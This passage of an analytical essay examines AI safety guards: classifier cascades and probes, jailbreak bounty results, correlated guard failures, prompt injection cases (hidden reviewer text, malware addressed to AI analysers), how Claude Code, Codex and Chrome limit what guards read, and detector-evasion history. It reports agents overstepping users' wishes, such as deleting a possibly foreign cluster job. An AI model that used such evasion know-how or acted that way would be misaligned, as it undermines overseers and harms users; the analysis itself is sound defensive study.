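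The system flagged 0.05% of queries, so it cleared about 109 of every 110 that the probe had escalated. Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop from 0.38% in 2025. That comparison overstates the improvement, because the old pair of classifiers refused only 0.073% of real traffic when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt it. The cascade without a probe refused 0.036%, less than the final system.

### What the red-teaming can settle

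Anthropic offered outside red-teamers up to $35,000 to break these systems with a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that would work on eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Language models scored each answer against a list of key information. An answer counted as a success if it scored at least half as high as one from a model without safeguards, and an attack that succeeded on more than five questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability.

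| System | Vulnerabilities found | Queries sent | Found per million queries | 95% range for that rate | Running cost (old system = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10 to 32 | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1 to 32 | 150 |
| Cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 3 to 21 | 27.8 |
| Probe with classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28 | 3.5 |

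The ranges come from a standard calculation that treats each discovery as a random event with a constant chance per query. They are wide because the counts are small. One more discovery would have raised the exchange classifier's rate from 8.8 to 13.3. If the exchange classifier were as easy to break as the old system, the fifteen vulnerabilities found in the two would tend to split in proportion to the queries made to each. Even then, there would be about a 25% chance of finding two or fewer in the exchange classifier. The identical rates for the exchange classifier and the cascade also don't show that the two are equally robust.

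Pooling the three newer systems gives somewhat better evidence. Red-teamers found eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries to these systems, against thirteen in 695,000 to the old one. If the underlying rate were the same, a split at least this favourable to the newer systems would occur about 4.5% of the time. So judging the whole exchange probably helped, but the data aren't sufficient to rank the newer systems against each other.

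Even these calculations are generous, because queries aren't independent trials and a red-teamer may send thousands while refining one idea. Anthropic also changed the conditions for the cascade and the final system, replacing four of the eight questions, raising the top reward and giving red-teamers practice questions with the scoring lists. Better-equipped red-teamers should have found more, so the figures may understate the improvement, but the new questions may also have been harder.

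Discovery times are also hard to interpret. Four of the thirteen attacks on the old system got answers to all eight questions, and their finders reported spending an average of 27 hours on them. The exchange classifier had one such attack, found after 100 hours. No single attack in the bounty programme got all eight answers from the cascade, but the five lesser ones took an average of 33 hours, and the only one against the final system took 30. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the final system's first vulnerability took longer to find than any other system's. However, the quickest of thirteen discoveries will usually be quicker than a single one, even if the systems are equally strong.

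The results of a bounty programme also depend on who takes part and on the time and tools they have. A footnote in the paper says that expert red-teamers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools. In a separate collaboration, testers from the US and British governments' AI institutes found a universal jailbreak that led Anthropic to rework the design of its safeguards.

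### Layers that miss the same attacks

The final system relies on two guards making different mistakes. If either guard can block an attack, only attacks that both miss get through. One guard might miss 10% of attacks and the other 17%, roughly the rates at which the Codex and Claude Code guards missed actions that overstepped a user's wishes. If their misses are independent, 0.10 × 0.17 = 1.7% of attacks get through. But if the weaker guard also misses every attack that the better one misses, 10% get through, the same as with the better guard alone.

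A cascade works differently, because an attack gets through when either guard misses it. Here are the results for 1,000 attacks.

| Overlap between the misses | Get through if either guard can block | Get through if both guards must flag |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 270 |
| As much as chance would produce | 17 | 253 |
| As much as possible | 100 | 170 |

When each guard can block an attack on its own, guards work better together if they miss different attacks. A cascade, however, loses the least detection when its low-compute check misses only attacks that the high-compute check would also miss. A designer therefore has to know how the verdicts are combined before deciding whether two guards should be alike.

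The overlap doesn't need to be complete to do harm. With miss rates a and b, and a correlation r between the misses, the share that gets past both guards is

a × b + r × √(a(1 − a) × b(1 − b))

For a = 0.10, b = 0.17 and r = 0.3, this is about 5.1%, three times the figure for independent guards.

Some overlap is likely when guards have similar origins. The cascade's two classifiers were both Anthropic language models that read the same text and learned from the same kind of data. Cunningham and colleagues compared how different guards ranked the red-teaming exchanges by suspiciousness. The two text classifiers' rankings agreed with each other more than the probe's ranking agreed with the Haiku 4.5 classifier's. Averaging the probe's and that classifier's scores also stopped more attacks than either did alone, and the gain was much larger than from averaging the two text classifiers' scores.

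This is good evidence that reading activations adds something another reader of the text would not, but it has two weaknesses. The agreement in ranking is measured over all the exchanges, whereas the formula requires the overlap among misses, which are few. Cunningham and colleagues also chose the weights for each average using the same data they tested it on, which tends to make averages look better than they are, though equal weights did almost as well for the probe and the Haiku 4.5 classifier.

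### The system in late 2026

By September 2026 Anthropic had extended the design from weapons to hacking. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a probe that screens all traffic and escalates anything related to cybersecurity. A trained classifier and the probe then jointly decide whether to block it. The probe's task is closer to that of OpenAI's topic filter than to detecting jailbreaks. Anthropic weighted the training data towards long agent tasks, which it considers the main route to widespread abuse.

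The system card names three outside testing organisations. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests without finding a universal jailbreak or getting a working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. Four of its sessions produced a working exploit, but a second, less capable model supplied the critical steps, and Anthropic's policy permitted Fable 5.1's contributions. A guard that judges one exchange at a time has no basis for blocking material that is acceptable in that exchange, just as a detector that reassembles one connection has no information about any other. 10a Labs sent over 6,700 prompts and got nothing it could turn into a weapon. Gray Swan built an automated attacker that got useful information on two of 200 harmful or ambiguous questions.

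Anthropic concludes that jailbreaking these safeguards is extremely difficult but not impossible. It now rates jailbreaks by how much they add to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks they work on, and how easy they are to find and to turn into an attack. These ratings are more informative than a count of jailbreaks, since one widely known jailbreak may do more damage than five that take experts a month to reproduce.

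The classifiers on Fable 5.1 block some legitimate defensive work, less than those on Fable 5 but more than those on Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in this field. Anthropic says it accepted a wider safety margin because of Fable 5.1's abilities.

Evidence from actual misuse is encouraging but limited. Anthropic (2026) described cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in which attackers used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. It found no malicious activity on Fable, or on Mythos, which is the same model as Fable with looser safeguards for vetted customers. The safeguards may have deterred attackers, or attackers may have preferred models that were easier to get. Anthropic could also only report the misuse it detected.

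Classifiers also offer no protection when they are switched off. Cunningham and colleagues had warned that bugs in the surrounding software can work as jailbreaks, however good the classifiers are. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, describes a much larger gap. Anthropic's own risk report disclosed that its biological classifiers had not been running on 133 million exchanges with contractors between May 2025 and April 2026. This gap would not have shown up in the red-teaming figures, which measure the system with its classifiers on.

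Since June 2026, Anthropic has also reused the guarded model's state to have the model assess its own conversations. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. After each of Claude's replies, the software adds a short instruction to assess the conversation. Claude then states whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved, whether Claude refused, and how urgently a person should review the case. This takes little extra compute because the software still holds the model's computations for the conversation, so Claude only has to process the instruction and write a few tokens.

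On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful and 94% of those it labelled high priority, with a false-positive rate of 1%. That rate would be far too high for a guard that blocks replies, but it is more tolerable for one that selects conversations for review. The 78% and 94% figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so they leave out any misuse that both missed.

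Self-assessment improves automatically as the guarded model improves, whereas a separate guard can fall behind. But the problem of shared mistakes returns, because the same model both answers and judges. If Claude answered a harmful request because it misunderstood the request, the same misunderstanding may shape its assessment. Zhang and colleagues use self-assessment alongside the classifiers, and report that it has uncovered large-scale misuse that their other methods had missed.

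## Text addressed to the guard, and limiting what the guard reads

A guard that misunderstands the same things as the model it guards can fail even when no one is trying to mislead it. An attacker can also put instructions to the guard in the material it inspects, telling it what verdict to give.

Suppose the employee's company has a guard that checks each web page before the assistant reads it. The guard's input contains the company's policy, a question about whether the page tries to instruct the assistant, and the page. The policy and question are instructions and the page is evidence, but the guard receives all three as one sequence of tokens. A sentence on the page that claims to change the policy can therefore affect the verdict much as a real change would.

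### Why developers can't simply separate the two

David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with SQL injection in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. SQL injection works when a website pastes a visitor's text into a command and the database runs part of that text. Parameterised queries fix the problem by sending the command and the text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. Many websites were slow to adopt the fix, and attacks peaked around 2010, but they are now rare.

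Language models have no equivalent of a parameterised query. Developers can label a passage as data, train the model to give it less weight than the operator's instructions, or scan it for signs of an attack. David C argues that all of these try to impose a distinction between data and instructions on a system that only predicts the next token, and that prompt injection may therefore never have a complete fix. Experiments by Yang and colleagues support this view: the models followed most of the injected sentences even though the software had reliably marked them as ordinary message text.

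Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a program that misuses its own authority on behalf of someone who has less. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and recommends limiting what they can do. One rule, which David C credits to a social media discussion between two developers, is that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. An assistant reading a stranger's email would then lose access to any tool the stranger shouldn't be able to use.

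A guard can't follow this rule, because it has to read the stranger's material to decide whether to let it pass. That decision is the guard's only privilege, and the stranger shouldn't control it. The damage is limited if the guard can only answer "allow" or "block". An attacker who steers it gets a wrong verdict, but still has to get the guarded model to do something harmful.

### A network detector that ran its attacker's code

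A bug can make a network detector take instructions from the packets it searches. *The Spread of the Witty Worm* (Shannon and Moore, 2004) analysed the best-known case. The worm spread from machine to machine without anyone's help and attacked security products made by Internet Security Systems, including RealSecure, one of the detectors that Ptacek and Newsham had tested six years earlier.

These products contained a module that interpreted application traffic. The part that handled ICQ, an instant-messaging service, had several buffer overflows, which are bugs that let a program copy more data into a block of memory than the block can hold. The excess can overwrite neighbouring memory and end up running as code. The module treated any packet with a certain port number as ICQ traffic, so a machine that inspected such a packet was vulnerable even if it didn't use ICQ.

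The security company eEye discovered the flaw on 8 March 2004, and announced it with the manufacturer ten days later, when fixed versions were available. Witty began spreading the next evening. It infected 110 machines in ten seconds, so quickly that whoever released it must have had a list of targets or already controlled some of them. Within about 45 minutes it had reached most of the roughly 12,000 vulnerable machines. It then overwrote random parts of their hard disks until they crashed.

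Shannon and Moore call Witty the first widespread worm to attack a security product. Its victims had all taken the trouble to install protective software and had about a day to update it. Shannon and Moore concluded that relying on users to install patches in time was unrealistic.

Still, a patch removed the flaw that Witty exploited. When a program copies too much data, a programmer can find the faulty line and add a length check that holds for every possible packet. A guard model has no such line to correct. Its developers can retrain it on attacks that worked, which makes similar attacks less likely to succeed, but they can't show that none will. Bugs like the one Witty exploited can occur only in the ordinary software around the guard, such as the code that opens files and images, where engineers can patch them as usual.

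### What research on judges has found

Al Masoud and colleagues searched the literature on the security of language-model judges, screening 863 works and reviewing 45 in detail. They found that judges have significant vulnerabilities and that people can manipulate their evaluations. They attribute many of these problems to inherent characteristics of language models, which agrees with David C's argument and suggests that switching to another vendor's judge won't solve them.

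Al Masoud and colleagues count three relevant publications in 2024 and 33 in 2025, so the field is young. Many of the 45 works they review use judges as tools for security tasks, such as finding flaws in code, so the evidence on attacks comes from a smaller number. They also found no standard way to measure how well a judge resists manipulation, so we can't use their review to estimate a typical success rate for attacks or to rank guards.

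Al Masoud and colleagues point out that judges are moving from grading outputs after the fact to making decisions inside running systems. Manipulating a judge that acts as a guard can let an attack through, which is more serious than distorting a benchmark score.

### Hidden text for AI reviewers

People tried this outside the laboratory in two public incidents in 2025. In the first, Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (2025) reported that 17 preprints (papers posted before peer review) contained hidden text telling AI tools to review them favourably. Their lead authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries. The authors hid the text from human readers, for example by printing it in white on a white page. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers*, the journal *Nature* found 18 such preprints ten days later, all related to computer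 science.

The targets were reviewers who paste a paper into a chatbot and submit what it writes. The chatbot then serves as an unofficial guard, because its opinion helps decide whether the conference accepts the paper. Some authors defended the practice as a response to such reviewers. One co-author, a professor at Waseda University in Japan, called it a counter to "lazy reviewers". Zicheng Lin, a psychologist at Yonsei University in South Korea, replied that the instructions consistently served the authors' own interests, which suggests they wanted to manipulate reviews, not merely catch people using AI.

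Institutions mostly agreed with Lin. The Korea Daily's *AI Command Manipulation Exposed in Papers from Washington, Columbia, KAIST* reports that KAIST, a South Korean university, called the practice unacceptable and promised guidelines on using AI. One of its professors planned to withdraw a paper. In July 2025, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) added a statement to its *Publication Ethics* that declared such text scientific misconduct. ICML didn't allow its reviewers to write reviews with language models, but it said that this was no excuse, just as a ban on reviewers taking bribes doesn't excuse an author who offers one.

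ICML found such text in a handful of papers it had already accepted. It reported the authors to its board but didn't reject the papers, because the conference was about a week away and many authors had probably booked their travel. Under the stricter 2026 rules in ICML's *Peer-review Ethics*, an author who plants such text may have every submission rejected, even if the co-authors knew nothing about it.

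*Nature* couldn't establish whether the hidden text had affected any reviews. ICML's organisers provided better evidence on whether models follow such text. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how they looked for reviewers who had agreed not to use a language model but used one anyway. They added a hidden instruction to every submitted paper, telling any model that read it to include two particular phrases in the review. They chose each paper's phrases at random from a list of 170,000, which allows more than 14 billion pairs, so a human reviewer was very unlikely to use both by chance. They put the probability of wrongly flagging even one review at 0.0001.

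The organisers flagged 795 reviews, about 1% of the total. After a person had checked each one, the organisers rejected 497 papers submitted by reviewers who had broken the rule. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most leading models had followed the hidden text more than 80% of the time.

This is good evidence that general-purpose models in early 2026 often followed instructions inside documents they were asked to assess, but it is weaker evidence about guards. Adding a phrase to a review is harmless, and a model that does so might still not follow an instruction to praise a bad paper. A model trained only to classify material may also be less likely than a chatbot to follow instructions. The count of 795 mainly reflects careless reviewers, since anyone who rewrote the model's text could have removed the phrases.

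The NeurIPS conference copied the method later in 2026. In The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), the computer scientist Sören Auer describes finding hidden text in a paper after converting it to another file format. Auer assumed that the authors had planted it and initially rejected the paper, then found similar text in a second paper and withdrew the objection. The organisers now tell reviewers who notice the text not to penalise the authors. A guard that scanned papers for hidden instructions would have the same difficulty, because such text can be misconduct or official policy depending on who put it there, and the page doesn't show who did.

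### Malware with a message for its analyser

Security companies increasingly use language models to examine suspicious programs and explain what they do. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes a program that an anonymous user in the Netherlands uploaded in early June 2025 to VirusTotal, a website that scans files for malware. The program, which its author had apparently named Skynet, contained text instructing any AI model that read the code to abandon its task and report that the program was clean.

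The attempt failed when Check Point Research gave the code to two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1. Both ignored the passage and carried on with the analysis. The program seemed half-finished, since it set up resources it never used and printed the collected data to the screen instead of sending it anywhere. Check Point could only guess at the author's motives.

Check Point published its analysis with the file's digital fingerprint, so that other defenders could recognise the file, and warned that better attempts would follow. It based this warning on the history of sandboxes, which are isolated machines where analysts run suspicious programs to watch what they do. After sandboxes became common, malware authors invented hundreds of ways to detect or escape them, several of which Skynet also used. Eli Smadja, a research manager at Check Point, called the case the start of a trend "that we all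 knew was coming", according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

The result comes from one clumsy message and two models, so it is weak evidence of how well AI analysers resist such text in general. But it shows that a malware writer had thought of the analyser as a target, as Ptacek and Newsham predicted intruders would with network detectors.

### Judging the action without reading what prompted it

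An AI reviewer has to read the paper it judges, and a malware analyser has to read the program it judges. But a guard that checks an agent's actions doesn't have to read everything the agent read. Hostile text is usually in the web pages and files that the agent read before acting, and the guard's designers can leave those out of its input.

Anthropic did this in auto mode, the setting in which a guard replaces the user's approval of Claude Code's actions. The guard at launch ran on the model Claude Sonnet 4.6. If u stands for the user's messages, a₁ to aₙ₋₁ for the agent's earlier tool calls and aₙ for the one awaiting approval, the guard computes

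verdict = g(u, a₁, …, aₙ)

This formula leaves out the results of the tool calls, such as the contents of a web page, and everything the agent writes for people to read, including its explanations and its descriptions of the tool calls. Anthropic removes the tool results because hostile text enters through them. It removes the agent's prose because the agent might talk the guard into a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had already approved a deletion.

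In the employee's case, a supplier's web page tells the assistant to attach the company's price list to an email. A guard like this one would read the employee's request to find the refund terms and send them to a colleague, and the assistant's call to the mail tool with the price list attached, but not the web page. The employee didn't ask for the price list to be sent, so the guard can block the email without seeing the page's instruction.

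An action guard can read less than the guarded model does because it already has the result of the model's decision. It needs the exact command that will run and enough context to decide whether the user authorised it. The condition for removing ambiguity, that the guard's view should contain enough information to work out the guarded model's view, applies to a guard that has to predict what the model will do with an input.

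Earlier commands are part of that context. If the agent writes a program to a file and then runs the file, the second command alone reveals almost nothing, so Anthropic instructs the guard to evaluate the program. The guard also treats a chain of linked commands as one action. Its default policy has more than twenty rules about what to block, such as sending internal data outside the company, turning off logging or skipping a safety check before releasing software. Users can change these rules and list the services they trust. By default, the guard trusts only the code repository the user is working in.

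Many actions never reach the guard. Claude Code automatically allows tools that can't change anything, such as file searches, and edits to files inside the project, which users can inspect and undo through version control. It also allows actions covered by narrow permissions that users have set up. But when auto mode starts, it suspends broad permissions, such as one that lets the agent run any Python program, because they would let the most dangerous commands bypass the guard.

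### Auto mode's error rates

Anthropic tested the guard's quick first stage alone, and then with the second, reasoning stage added. The tests used 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, 52 real actions in which an agent overstepped its user's wishes, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data to outsiders.

| Stage | Harmless real actions blocked (n = 10,000) | Real overeager actions missed (n = 52) | Synthetic data theft missed (n = 1,000) |
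|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage, which adds reasoning, mainly removes false alarms. It clears 810 of every 850 harmless actions that the first stage flags, or 95%. It also clears about 4% of the data thefts and about 11% of the overeager actions that the first stage caught. It therefore separates harmless actions from thefts better than from overeager actions, where the guard has to decide what the user agreed to.

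The 17% figure is uncertain. It corresponds to about nine of 52 actions, and a standard calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic says the set is small because each case requires a real session in which Claude attempted something dangerous. The data-theft figure is based on many more cases, but they are synthetic, and real ones may be easier or harder.

### More context and less context

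When Anthropic also showed the guard the agent's messages and the tool results, the guard did worse on the 52 overeager actions. Anthropic thinks a shorter transcript is easier to read and gives the agent's own account of events less influence over the verdict.

This result is surprising, because extra information shouldn't hurt a perfect judge, which can always ignore it. But the overeager actions came from ordinary sessions in which the agent was trying to help, so the comparison measures the effects of length and framing, not of prompt injection. The main argument for hiding tool results from the guard is that text can't steer a guard that never reads it.

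Anthropic also tried a version of the guard that read only the tool calls, without the user's messages. It missed the fewest dangerous actions of any version, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. Deleting a folder, for example, looks dangerous when the guard can't see that the user requested it.

The version that Anthropic chose still doesn't show the guard where the details of an action came from. Suppose a user asks the agent to cancel a job running on a shared computer cluster, and the agent moves to cancel "job abc123". The agent may have looked up the user's jobs and found this one, or it may have made up the name. The tool results would show which, but the guard can't read them. Anthropic says it accepts this limitation in exchange for resistance to injection.

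This drawback is real, because Anthropic's incident log contains a similar case. A user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched the cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it could have belonged to someone else. Auto mode blocks such actions because the user never named the target. A guard that applies this rule strictly will sometimes also stop an agent that has identified the right job.

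Hiding tool results from the guard doesn't fully shield it from hostile text, because the agent reads that text and then writes the commands that the guard reads. Anthropic acknowledges that an injection that takes over the agent might then get past the guard too, so it runs a separate probe on tool results before the agent reads them. If the probe finds what looks like an injection, it adds a warning for the agent to treat the content with suspicion and keep to the user's request. The handoff checks on subagents extend the same protection to delegated work.

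By August 2026 Anthropic had given the guard some more context. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the guard now receives information on whether the destination of a code upload is public, private or trusted. The command alone may not show whether the code is going to the team's private repository, which is routine, or to a public one, which may be a leak. The guard also receives the repository's current status before a command that could discard unsaved work. Anthropic made these additions after a trial in which Apollo Research, a safety organisation, attacked the guard.

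These additions differ from the tool results that Anthropic still withholds. Claude Code's own software checks whether a repository is public, so an attacker who plants text on a web page can't change the answer. Who could have written the context therefore matters more than how much of it there is.

Anthropic also now tells the guard never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service, even if the user appears to have asked for them. For these actions, it no longer matters if the guard misjudges whether the user consented, but the guard still has to recognise that an action is forbidden.

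### Chrome's critic reads only metadata

Google limited what its guard reads even further. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a browser agent, based on Google's Gemini models, that can shop or fill in forms for a user. One model, the planner, reads web pages and proposes each step. A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, then decides whether the step serves the user's goal, and can veto it. The critic receives only metadata about the proposed action and no unfiltered web content, so a web page can't address it directly. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026), a Google post from August 2026, still describes the critic this way.

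Parker concedes that the critic has less context, but says its job is also simpler because it only approves or rejects. This argument holds for some steps. If a user asks for a T-shirt and the planner proposes a bank transfer, the metadata should be enough to reject the step. If the user asks for the cheapest blue T-shirt and the planner adds one to the basket, the critic can check that the step fits the request, but probably not whether the page listed a cheaper shirt.

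Alongside the critic, Google uses other restrictions that need less judgement. For each task, Chrome limits the agent to relevant websites. In the full design, it keeps one list of sites the agent may read and another of sites where it may also click and type, although the first version had only the second list. The component that decides which sites are relevant doesn't read web content either. A fixed rule lets the planner visit a web address it made up only if the address is a known public one, because made-up addresses could carry private data in their text. The agent also asks the user before it opens banking or medical sites, and tries to ask before it completes a purchase or sends a message.

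David C recommends this kind of safeguard because text can't override a fixed rule. With the safeguard in place, the critic doesn't have to catch everything. A separate classifier scans each page for injections while the planner works, and can stop actions based on a page it flags. Neither Parker nor Berschadski gives error rates for the critic, so its accuracy with so little context is unknown. Google offers up to $20,000 to researchers who breach the agent's security boundaries.

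### Codex's reviewer reads a compact transcript

The reviewer in Codex reads much more. According to OpenAI, the reviewer's input typically includes the user's messages, the updates the agent has shown the user, relevant tool calls and their outputs, and the exact action awaiting approval. The reviewer can also run read-only checks to find missing information, though it rarely does.

| Guard | What it reads | What its designers leave out |
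|---|---|---|
| Chrome's User Alignment Critic | Metadata about the proposed action, which it compares with the user's goal | Unfiltered web content |
| Claude Code's auto mode | User's messages, agent's tool calls, some facts about the repository | Agent's messages, tool outputs |
| Codex's Auto-review | User's messages, agent's visible updates, relevant tool calls and outputs, exact request | Agent's hidden reasoning |

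The Codex reviewer can therefore answer the question about job abc123 if the compact transcript includes the output in which the agent found the job. But reading the transcript also exposes the reviewer to any hostile text in that output and to the agent's own description of what it is doing.

OpenAI's documentation also describes a way for users to consent explicitly. After a denial, the user can approve that exact action for one retry. Codex adds a marker to the transcript with the authority of a developer's instruction, and the reviewer takes it into account when it considers the action again. The reviewer can still refuse if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial. This should help with errors like those in auto mode, where the guard mistook a vague request for permission, but only after a denial.

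OpenAI's own results suggest that the extra reading doesn't severely weaken the reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues reported recall of 90.3% on overeager actions and 99.3% on the main kinds of prompt injection. They also reported a score of 96.1% on the hard version of MonitoringBench, but that test counts a success if the reviewer would reject at least one action in a run, which gives it several chances. A reviewer with an independent 66% chance of rejecting each of three harmful actions would also score about 96%.

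These figures aren't directly comparable with auto mode's lower recall of 83% on overeager actions and 94.3% on data theft. OpenAI tested synthetic overeager actions, while Anthropic tested real ones, and the companies chose their cases separately. The reviewers also ran on different models. Trębacz and colleagues used GPT-5.4 Thinking with little reasoning, and found that more capable models were better at spotting risks and working out what users wanted. The difference in recall could therefore come from the model, the test cases or the amount of context.

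### Trajectory Labs' comparison

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, one of the firms that later tested Claude Fable 5.1, to run the same attacks against both systems, using the public versions of Claude Code and Codex as of 17 July 2026. In each of the 72 scenarios, hostile text in a tool's output or on a web page was meant to make the agent do something irreversible, such as leaking sensitive data or committing financial fraud. Trajectory Labs withheld the scenarios from Anthropic and ran each one ten times, for a total of 720 attempts per configuration.

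| Agent and mode | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Latest Claude models, no guard | 0.09% on average |
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, auto mode | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, no guard | 19.03% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, Auto-review | 5.83% |

These results don't strongly support showing the guard less, because the table mostly compares the agents. Even without a guard, the attacks almost never succeeded against the Claude models. If the average covers the same three models, 0.09% is about two successes in 2,160 attempts, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop, and a much worse guard could also have scored zero.

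The Codex figures are more informative about the guard, because the attacks often worked without one. With the guard, successes fell from 137 in 720 attempts to 42, a reduction of 69%. This is far below the 99.3% recall that OpenAI reported for injections, but the measurements differ. OpenAI's figure is the share of synthetic harmful actions that the reviewer denied. Trajectory Labs measured complete attacks, and the reviewer checks only actions that need approval. Trajectory Labs ran its test with browser tools it had built, and Codex decides whether such tools need approval partly from labels their developers attach. Some of the 42 successful attacks may therefore never have reached the reviewer.

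Trajectory Labs optimised the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an earlier model that isn't in the results. This might have made them more effective against other Claude models than against GPT-5.6 Sol, unless Anthropic had trained the newer models to resist similar attacks. Both products used the same browser tools, which made the comparison fairer but left out the protections in the companies' own browser extensions. GPT-5.6 Sol ran at its maximum reasoning setting and the Claude models at a high one. OpenAI's models did worse when they used a browser through screenshots than when tools returned text. Anthropic notes that OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before the results appeared, which could change them.

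Finding zero successes doesn't rule out a low success rate. If all 720 attempts on a model were independent, the true rate could still be up to about 0.4%. But ten runs of one scenario are likely to turn out alike. If they always did, there would be only 72 independent trials, and the true rate for attacks of this kind could be as high as 4%.

### What the guard gives up

A test that could settle the matter would run one guard on one agent and vary only what the guard reads. Suppose that with the full context, hostile text steers the guard into approving a fraction s of harmful actions that it would otherwise block. With the restricted context, the guard instead approves a fraction d because the evidence against them was in the part it couldn't read. If the guard is otherwise equally good, restricting its view reduces misses when

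d < s

For the price list, d should be small, because the guard can see that the attachment doesn't match the request without reading the web page. For the job on the cluster, d could be large, because the user's request and the command look the same whether or not the agent has found the right job. s depends on how well the guard resists steering, which can change when attackers improve their methods or developers retrain the guard. The sensible amount of context may therefore differ between tasks and between generations of guard.

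None of the three companies has published s and d for its own guard. Anthropic came closest with its experiment on fuller transcripts, but it used no hostile text and published no figures. The comparison would also have to include false alarms, because a guard that lacks evidence can block more, as the version without the user's messages did.

Designers can rarely withhold material from a guard that judges content. A classifier that checks replies for dangerous chemistry has to read the replies, and a judge of research papers has to read the papers. An activation probe is partly protected from text addressed to it, because it only does arithmetic on a model's activations and has no instructions for an attacker to override. However, text can still steer the model that produces those activations.

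Designers of action guards can recover some of the lost evidence by having ordinary software supply it, as Anthropic did with repository status. The same approach might help with the cluster, where a program could look up who owns job abc123 and pass only the owner's name to the guard. But somebody has to write a lookup for each kind of fact, and an agent with hundreds of tools will often need one that nobody has written. The Codex reviewer's read-only checks are more flexible, but a file the reviewer opens to find a missing fact may also contain text addressed to it.

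## Retraining and testing a guard against attackers who adapt

A guard can classify a harmful request as harmless even when it reads exactly what the guarded model reads and nothing in the text is addressed to the guard. In the notation used earlier, vG(x) = vM(x) and h(vM(x)) = 1, but g returns "allow".

Developers usually retrain a guard on the inputs it misjudged. This works against people who keep sending the same kind of input, but attackers who adapt will look for other kinds that the guard misjudges. Designers of intrusion detectors had the same problem with detectors that learned what normal behaviour looks like.

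### Attacks that resemble normal behaviour

Many detectors search for signatures, which are patterns taken from known attacks. An attacker can often evade them by changing the attack slightly. An anomaly detector instead learns how a system normally behaves and flags anything unusual, so a new variant of an old attack should still stand out.

Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, showed that an attacker can modify a known attack to evade a detector. They studied pH, which monitored system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file or start another program. pH recorded the short runs of calls that occurred when nobody was attacking the machine, and later counted any runs it had not recorded. Wagner and Soto modified an existing attack on a file-transfer server so that it had much the same effect but contained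 only runs that pH had recorded. pH counted no mismatches, so no alarm threshold would have caught the attack.

The attack was possible partly because pH did not check the details of each call, so it could not distinguish opening a shared library from opening the password file. Wagner and Soto recommended that detectors also check these details and keep their record of normal behaviour as small and precise as possible. They tested only one attack, on one program and one detector, and never ran the disguised version on a protected machine. They concluded that the risk was real but couldn't say how large it was.

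Similar attacks worked on network traffic. A detector called PAYL learned how often each byte value occurred in normal traffic. Attackers already had tools that made every copy of an attack look different, but the copies still didn't look like normal traffic. In *Polymorphic Blending Attacks*, Fogla, Sharif and colleagues (2006) evaded PAYL by matching the byte frequencies of their attacks to those of normal traffic.

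Both detectors measured something an attacker could change and still have the attack work. A guard model has the same weakness if it relies on vocabulary, tone or format. The substance of a request is probably harder to disguise, because in Anthropic's tests disguises also made the guarded model's answers less accurate.

By 2010 researchers had proposed many intrusion detectors that learned from data, but operators rarely used them. In *Outside the Closed World*, published that year, Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson argued that machine learning is better at finding more of what it has already seen than at finding something new. They also pointed to the serious consequences of errors, the great variety of normal traffic and the shortage of good test data. Guard models have one advantage because their developers train them on harmful examples as well as harmless ones. But an attacker who adapts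 will look for harmful material unlike those examples.

### Keeping the detector secret

Wagner and Soto assumed that the attacker knows how the detector works, since the code of any widely used detector is likely to leak. By contrast, companies that sold detectors often kept their signatures secret, partly to stop competitors from copying them, and claimed that secrecy also made their products harder to evade.

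Mutz, Kruegel and colleagues (2005), in *Reverse Engineering of Network Signatures*, tested the claim on RealSecure, whose signatures were secret, and Snort, whose signatures were public. By observing how RealSecure's program processed traffic, they learned enough about its signatures to produce versions of an Apache web server attack that RealSecure missed. They did the same with Snort. They concluded that secrecy gives only limited protection and may create a false sense of security, although they tested only one commercial product.

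They also described what an attacker gains from knowing the signature a detector uses for an attack. The detector misses any input that carries out the attack without matching the signature. An input that matches the signature without carrying out the attack causes a false alarm, which an attacker can trigger on purpose. A guard model's policy and threshold also define a set of inputs that it flags, although nobody can write out that set.

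Attackers can download many guard models and test inputs on them privately. A company can keep its own guard's weights and policy secret, but users find out when it blocks something, and an attacker can learn a little from each block about what the guard catches. Secrecy may still slow attackers and give the company time to notice repeated attempts.

Secrecy is much more useful for test attacks. If outside testers withhold some of their attacks from the developer, the developer can't adjust the guard to them, and the results are better evidence of how the guard will handle new attacks.

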